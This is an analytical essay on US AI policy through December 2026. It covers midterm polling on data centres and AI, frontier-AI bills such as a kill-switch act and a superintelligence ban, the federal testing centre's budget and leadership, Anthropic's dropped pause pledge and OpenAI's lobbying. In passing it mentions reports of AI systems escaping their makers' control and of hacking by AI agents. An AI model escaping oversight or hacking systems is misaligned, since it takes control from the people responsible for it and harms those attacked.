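### What voters objected to

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports the NBC exit poll figures that both camps now cite. Some 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56%. According to other reports of the poll, the question also covered AI. Two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

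The 56% does not mean that AI decided most votes, because voters could name any number of major factors. Larger shares named government corruption, the cost of living, the war in Iran and immigration enforcement, according to the Center for AI Safety. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* lists anger over prices and the war among the reasons Republicans lost so many in 2026. Hashim, who favours strong AI rules, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that this was not "the AI election", although its winners would decide what happens to AI.

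Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres had a modest effect on voting. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey in which people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. The direction of cause is uncertain, since voters who already liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted the candidate's view. CBS News (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but voted Republican anyway.

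People can oppose data centres without sharing the safety camp's central fear. Voters backed the industry's opponents in 40 of 41 local ballot measures by early counts, and Democrats ran 659 advertisements mentioning data centres in this cycle, after running none between 2020 and 2024. But when The Conversation's researchers asked opponents why they objected, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed general distrust of AI or the industry.

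An October poll asked about the dangers separately, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

| Share of Americans who see a "high risk" of | Percentage |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 |
| The loss of many jobs | 65 |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62 |
| Greater economic inequality | 54 |
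| Human extinction | 33 |

A third of the population sees a high risk of extinction, which is a lot of people but half the number who worry about jobs. The figure for hacking matters more to the camp's immediate prospects, because voters, intelligence officials and safety researchers all recognise the danger of an attack by an AI system. In a CNBC poll that month, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed safety rules, while 32% preferred that they continue to avoid falling behind China, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. That result matches the safety camp's programme much more closely than the votes on data centres do.

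The Center for AI Safety warns its supporters not to treat opposition to data centres as the same thing as AI safety. A company that cannot build a data centre in one state will build it in another, or abroad. Engineers can also make models more capable without more computing power, so a dangerous system could emerge before a shortage of data centres slowed development.

### What the new Congress can do

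Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Several incoming members are known for their work on AI. Scott Wiener and Rutinel wrote state AI laws, and Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants a ban on superintelligence. Opinion among existing members has also shifted. Ted Lieu, who in 2024 would not legislate until someone explained the threat, now plans a bill requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

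Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main proposals for frontier models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D) | Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
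| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (D) | NIST would lead a process for testing and verifying models |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Victims of hacking by AI agents could sue developers and operators |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a federal agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act would write into law a government power much like the one Lutnick used against Fable 5, and would set a test for using it. The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further by banning superintelligence. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, which Anthropic and OpenAI already claim for their models. If a system had to meet only one criterion, the ban might cover products on sale today.

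Trump can veto any of these bills. An override takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Passing a bill is easier, since they would need only four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find politically difficult to veto. They tried neither in 2025, when they were in the minority, so there is little evidence of how he would respond.

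Congress also has powers that don't require the president's signature. Committees can hold hearings and subpoena companies and officials, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would print enough subpoenas to require "new forests". Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the planned subjects of investigation. Democrats have not agreed on who will lead the investigations, and incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI that would take over some of their responsibilities.

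The House also has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer chair it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. A caucus cannot pass laws or issue subpoenas, but this one plans to draft bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions. Members would use their contacts to find out what happened and tell Congress. That would give legislators their own source of information in an emergency like the one in June, when Commerce did not share its evidence.

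States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, each of which could now pass a bill like SB 53 unless Congress preempts such laws first.

### The danger of becoming a Democratic cause

In March 2026 neither party had a clear advantage on AI. An NBC poll reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) found that 20% of voters thought Republicans handled AI better and 19% thought Democrats did, while a third thought neither did a good job. Even on data centres the evidence is mixed. A September poll reported in TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) found Republicans slightly ahead on trust, 42% to 40%, and the CNBC poll a month later found Democrats ahead, 32% to 24%. The two polls used different questions and samples, so they are weak evidence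 that opinion changed.

Opinion on AI's dangers already differs by party. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. CNBC found that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress prepared rules, and 27% wanted a pause. The gap between the parties could grow if Democrats make AI regulation their cause and Trump keeps calling the fears behind it a hoax, because many voters adopt their party's view on unfamiliar subjects.

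The safety camp has backed candidates in both parties through Public First, which runs one super PAC for each. Its winning candidates included Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. But several Republicans the camp had helped lost their seats. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had called his state the future centre of AI development, announced a halt to new data-centre permits during the campaign and still lost. Republicans who want to distance themselves from the industry have little evidence that voters will reward them for it.

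*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that Democrats won in so many different places that they agree on little, and that voters will judge them in 2028 by what they have achieved. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan urges the party not to wait until 2028. Progressives who favour a pause will press for strong bills that Trump would veto, while members from conservative states will want something that can pass. Opponents of abortion faced a similar choice after *Dobbs*, when victory left them without a common target.

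Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. He is right about the votes, though he had an obvious interest in lowering their ambitions. Trahan has added duties to the safety camp's leading bill for companies whose models help to build their successors. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author in the House, had not agreed to her changes by 1 December. She may go ahead without him, in which case the bill would lose its Republican co-author and still need the votes of four Republican senators.

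## How much the administration changed the balance

By December 2026 no federal rule required AI developers in general to report on their frontier models, while California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law that did. The Trump administration clearly ended the federal reporting requirement, but how far it caused the other changes of those two years is harder to judge, because the industry's spending, China's progress, politics in other rich countries and the models themselves were also changing.

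### Three dates compared

The table starts in January 2025, just before the inauguration. Its last row uses a question the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked since 2021 about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Indicator | January 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
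|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal duties on frontier developers | A mandatory survey, with quarterly reports proposed | None | None in general; conditions on Anthropic |
| Testing body's yearly appropriation | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Testing body's staff | Permanent director in post | About 420 fewer people across NIST, its parent agency | No permanent director |
| State frontier safety laws signed | 0 | 2 | 3 |
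| Company safety commitments | Anthropic pledges to pause if its safeguards fall behind | Same pledge | No pause pledge; six companies promise controls and outside auditors |
| Adults more concerned than excited about AI | 51% (August 2024) | 50% (June 2025) | Different question: two thirds of midterm voters expect more harm than good |

The administration may yet restore part of the federal reporting duty it abolished. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter reportedly proposes to examine whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. This duty would be narrower than Biden's, which applied before anything had gone wrong. The task force must also report on the consequences of excessive regulation, and Sacks is one of its outside participants.

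### The testing body's money and independence

The budget changed less than anything else in the table. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a vendor's blog post and the weakest source in the table, puts the two previous years at the same level. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, raised available funding to about $15 million a year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report, calculates that the British institute gets about eight times CAISI's appropriation. Most of that gap probably dates from Biden's time, so it is poor evidence that Trump underfunded CAISI. But models became far more capable in those two years, so the same money bought less oversight.

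IFP estimated that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything the AI Action Plan assigned it would cost $84 million. The administration asked Congress for roughly the smaller sum. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, report that the request for the 2027 fiscal year would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million; IFP puts the request at $27 million. The same request would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall by about 14%, so testing was one of the few things at NIST that the White House wanted to expand. The White House prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the security scares of 2026 cannot have been the motive.

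Republicans in Congress were willing to go at least as far. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. He explained that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

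The administration did more to change who controlled the testers at CAISI. Collin Burns became its director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, resigned after three months, and the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then took over as acting director. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its new scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities.

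By October the body had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a story in The Information, described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to Michael Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers quoted by ABC News thought closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Others feared the White House would soften findings the industry disliked.

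The critics have the better evidence so far, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. Secret results can still help officials who want to fix a problem quietly, but they cannot alert legislators to a problem the White House prefers to ignore. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement on the 2025 renaming, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name. He was right that the testing would continue, but nobody outside government could have known in 2025 that the published reports would stop.

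### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped models by how dangerous their abilities were and set the safeguards that each level required. If Anthropic could not put a level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level, it would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that the frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

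Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February, describing it as an effort to keep what had worked and fix what had not. The new version drops the pledge to pause. In it, Anthropic commits to publishing reports, with some redactions, on the risks its models pose, and says it aims to have independent outsiders review them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

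The company gave several reasons, and Futurism highlighted one, an "anti-regulatory political climate". An executive also told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The two reasons are related, because a law that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful, and by 2026 Washington was not going to pass one. But it had not passed one under Biden either, and his executive order had no provision for a pause. Competition would have put pressure on the pledge under any president. A company relaxing its own rule also has an obvious motive to blame outside circumstances.

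*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by one of the people who promoted such policies, gives the political explanation more weight. The writer had hoped that governments would treat companies' voluntary practices as a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and thought those practices might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. A substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal for the writer. On this account, Anthropic's pledge was partly meant to give legislators something to copy, and it lost much of that purpose in Washington after January 2025.

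State law did not fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but it lets them revise a plan, even to weaken it, as long as they explain the change.

### What OpenAI asked of Washington

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking the White House for protection from state AI laws. At a hearing that May, Ted Cruz asked Altman how much harm a European-style system of prior approval would do, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

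OpenAI began to change course before Trump's return, when it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. TIME had reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. Its private position may therefore have moved less than its public one. A friendlier government made it easier to ask openly for less regulation.

In 2026 OpenAI stopped asking for less and less oversight. It supported the order on voluntary reviews that Trump cancelled in May, and it urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. If the industry had simply been adapting to the president's mood, OpenAI would not have done this. The timing suggests that it was responding to what the new models could do.

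### Public opinion soured earlier

Pew found 37% of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. By August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the figure was 52%, and it stayed within two points of that through June 2025. Neither Biden's executive order on AI nor Trump's revocation of it visibly changed public opinion.

The midterm exit poll is only loosely comparable with those figures, because it surveyed voters instead of all adults and asked about harm to society, not feelings. But AI clearly mattered more in elections by 2026. People had disliked the technology for years without voting on it. Data centres gave them something to vote against, and both camps' campaigns repeatedly raised the subject.

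### Four rival explanations

Money is the most familiar alternative explanation, but it probably explains who had access to Trump better than it explains the policy he had already promised. If money were the main cause, policy should have moved in the industry's direction wherever companies lobbied, whichever party was in power. This partly happened in California and New York, where Democratic governors vetoed or weakened safety bills. But the dates in Washington do not fit well. Trump promised to cancel Biden's order in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him. The industry's super PACs appeared in August 2025, after he had revoked the order and published the AI Action Plan. The companies also failed to get the law they most wanted, a ban on state regulation.

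The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model, apparently at much lower cost, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Alarm about DeepSeek does not seem to have driven the main policy decisions, since Trump signed both January orders before the markets reacted. DeepSeek's success may have made it easier to win support for the Action Plan, but Biden's national security adviser had already put rivalry with China at the centre of AI policy in October 2024.

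The administration also did not act like a government preoccupied with its rivalry with China. It approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. In the summer of 2026, after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model, officials considered restricting Chinese open models. NDTV reports that Sacks objected, saying regulation should address security risks and not shield American companies from foreign competition.

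France and Britain had begun turning toward growth before Trump took office, which suggests a general shift. An American president of either party might therefore have talked less about catastrophe in 2025 than Biden had in 2023. But Britain kept its AI institute and funded it generously, and the EU kept its AI Act, though both wanted investment just as badly. A government could pursue growth without abolishing reporting that took companies a few hundred hours a year.

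If AI's own progress were driving policy, policy changes should follow releases and accidents. This explanation fits 2026 better than any other. Mythos prompted the June order, Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to the recall, and Trump asked companies for what he called self-policing after reports of systems escaping their makers' control. The explanation fits 2025 poorly, because models improved quickly that year while the federal government required less of their makers.

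Only the change of president explains when the federal duty ended. The other explanations account for much of what followed, including Anthropic's change of policy and the administration's partial return to testing.

### The states as a rough comparison

State governments faced the same AI models, lobbyists and news from China as Washington, but without an accelerationist administration. Over two years, the states enacted their first three frontier safety laws, while the federal government ended its only compulsory survey. If the states show what Washington would have done without an accelerationist administration, then the administration accounts for all of that difference.

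The comparison overstates the administration's effect in one respect, because states act partly in response to federal inaction. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who withdrew his own safety bill after White House pressure, told a December panel that states had stepped in because Congress had failed to act, according to Keith. Fewer legislatures might have acted if a federal reporting rule had been in place. The comparison understates the effect in another respect, because Utah might have passed a fourth law without the White House pressure. All three states that did legislate had Democratic governors and legislatures, so they are a better guide to what a Democratic administration would have done than to what a neutral one would have done.

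The content of the laws is more informative than their number. In both California and New York, the industry lobbied without an ally in charge and got rid of the strongest duties, but had to accept disclosure requirements. Biden's federal order had required little more than disclosure, and under Trump the industry escaped that requirement too.

That suggests roughly how much difference the administration made. Lobbying alone defeated the safety camp's stronger proposals, and the administration ended the federal reporting requirement. The administration also tried to remove the state laws but had not succeeded by December 2026.

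### What Harris would probably have kept

The safest assumption about a Harris presidency is that she would have kept Biden's AI order, which was written while she was vice president and would have stayed in force without any action. Commerce would probably also have finished its quarterly reporting rule, proposed two months before the election, though a court might have doubted that a defence production law could support permanent safety reporting. The AI Safety Institute would probably have kept its name, and it would surely not have lost a director for having worked at Anthropic.

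The effect of a Harris win on legislation and funding is less certain. If Republicans had still won both chambers of Congress, they would have had no more reason to pass a frontier safety law under Harris than they had under Biden. They would also have set the AI Safety Institute's appropriation, which might well have stayed at $10 million. Harris could have vetoed a ban on state AI laws, so its supporters might not have tried to pass it.

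Harris did not reliably side with the safety camp either, as her 2023 London speech had shown. In September 2024 she told donors in New York that she would encourage innovative technologies such as AI and digital assets while protecting consumers. As president, she might also have softened Biden's diffusion rule on chip exports.

One can only guess what she would have done about Mythos. Her officials could have demanded test results and might have had some warning, but they would have had no clearer power to stop a release than Lutnick had. The safety camp might also have been politically weaker. Without the attempted ban on state laws, its donors would have had much less reason to build super PACs, and its experts could have gone on advising officials in private.

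### Did the investors make their own ally?

Investors who wanted less regulation helped elect Trump, who then reduced it. If their influence was already rising in 2024, it could explain both his victory and his policies, and his administration would partly have been carrying out a change that was coming anyway. This reading is supported by the industry's campaign in Washington that spring, which had made Ted Lieu and other legislators less keen on new rules.

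Trump made his promise to the party's base before the investors arrived, and he would probably have kept it without them, which limits how much their support can explain. Few voters chose a president because of AI. Elon Musk, the technology industry's largest donor, spent more than $250 million on the election, but he had publicly supported SB 1047 that August, so his money cannot simply be counted as accelerationist.

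The investors' support mattered more after the vote, when Trump had jobs to fill. Sacks, who had raised money for him, ran AI policy for more than a year. A Republican president without those supporters would still have revoked the order, but he might have chosen a different adviser, who might not have called the president in May 2026 to argue against voluntary testing. Reverse causation is strongest in the appointment of insiders, because the accelerationists helped create the access they later used.

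### The four expectations

Movement theory suggested that a camp with allies in office would win from inside the government, with little protest. The evidence supports this. Officials from the camp or close to it drafted the AI Action Plan, and a few private conversations stopped the 90-day review on the day Trump was due to sign it. The camp's clearest failure came when preemption went to Congress, where voters were paying attention. Investors rarely protest, so the absence of protest is weak evidence. The industry started funding elections after its allies in government had failed to deliver preemption, which is stronger evidence.

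The evidence partly supports the expectation that the safety camp would grow and move to other arenas. It did both, with new super PACs, state laws and a caucus in the House. But the attempt to ban state laws did more to set off the growth than the loss of the White House did. The theory also did not predict that part of the industry would fund the resistance, and it cannot distinguish the effect of losing an ally from the effect of alarm at new models.

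The evidence partly supports the theory's prediction that the administration would back the accelerationists only while that suited its own coalition, but this is the weakest of the three partial results. Trump gave up the ban on state laws when it threatened his tax bill, and he signed a reduced testing order 12 days after cancelling the larger one. Yet he kept pursuing preemption after most Republican governors objected, and he called fears of catastrophe a "hoax" two months before an election in which most voters expected AI to do more harm than good. Loyalty to donors, or his own dislike of regulation, outweighed the coalition's interests more often than the theory predicts.

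The evidence also partly supports the expectation that gains made by executive action would be easy to undo. Trump ended the reporting duty in Biden's order on his first day, but the testing institute, NIST's guidance and most rules on agencies' own use of AI survived. The order's central definition, a threshold of 10^26 training operations, has also lasted. Broadband Breakfast notes that the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models above that threshold.

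The accelerationists' executive gains have not faced the same test, because no president who opposes them has taken office. The recall of Fable 5 is a discouraging sign for them because it came from their own ally.
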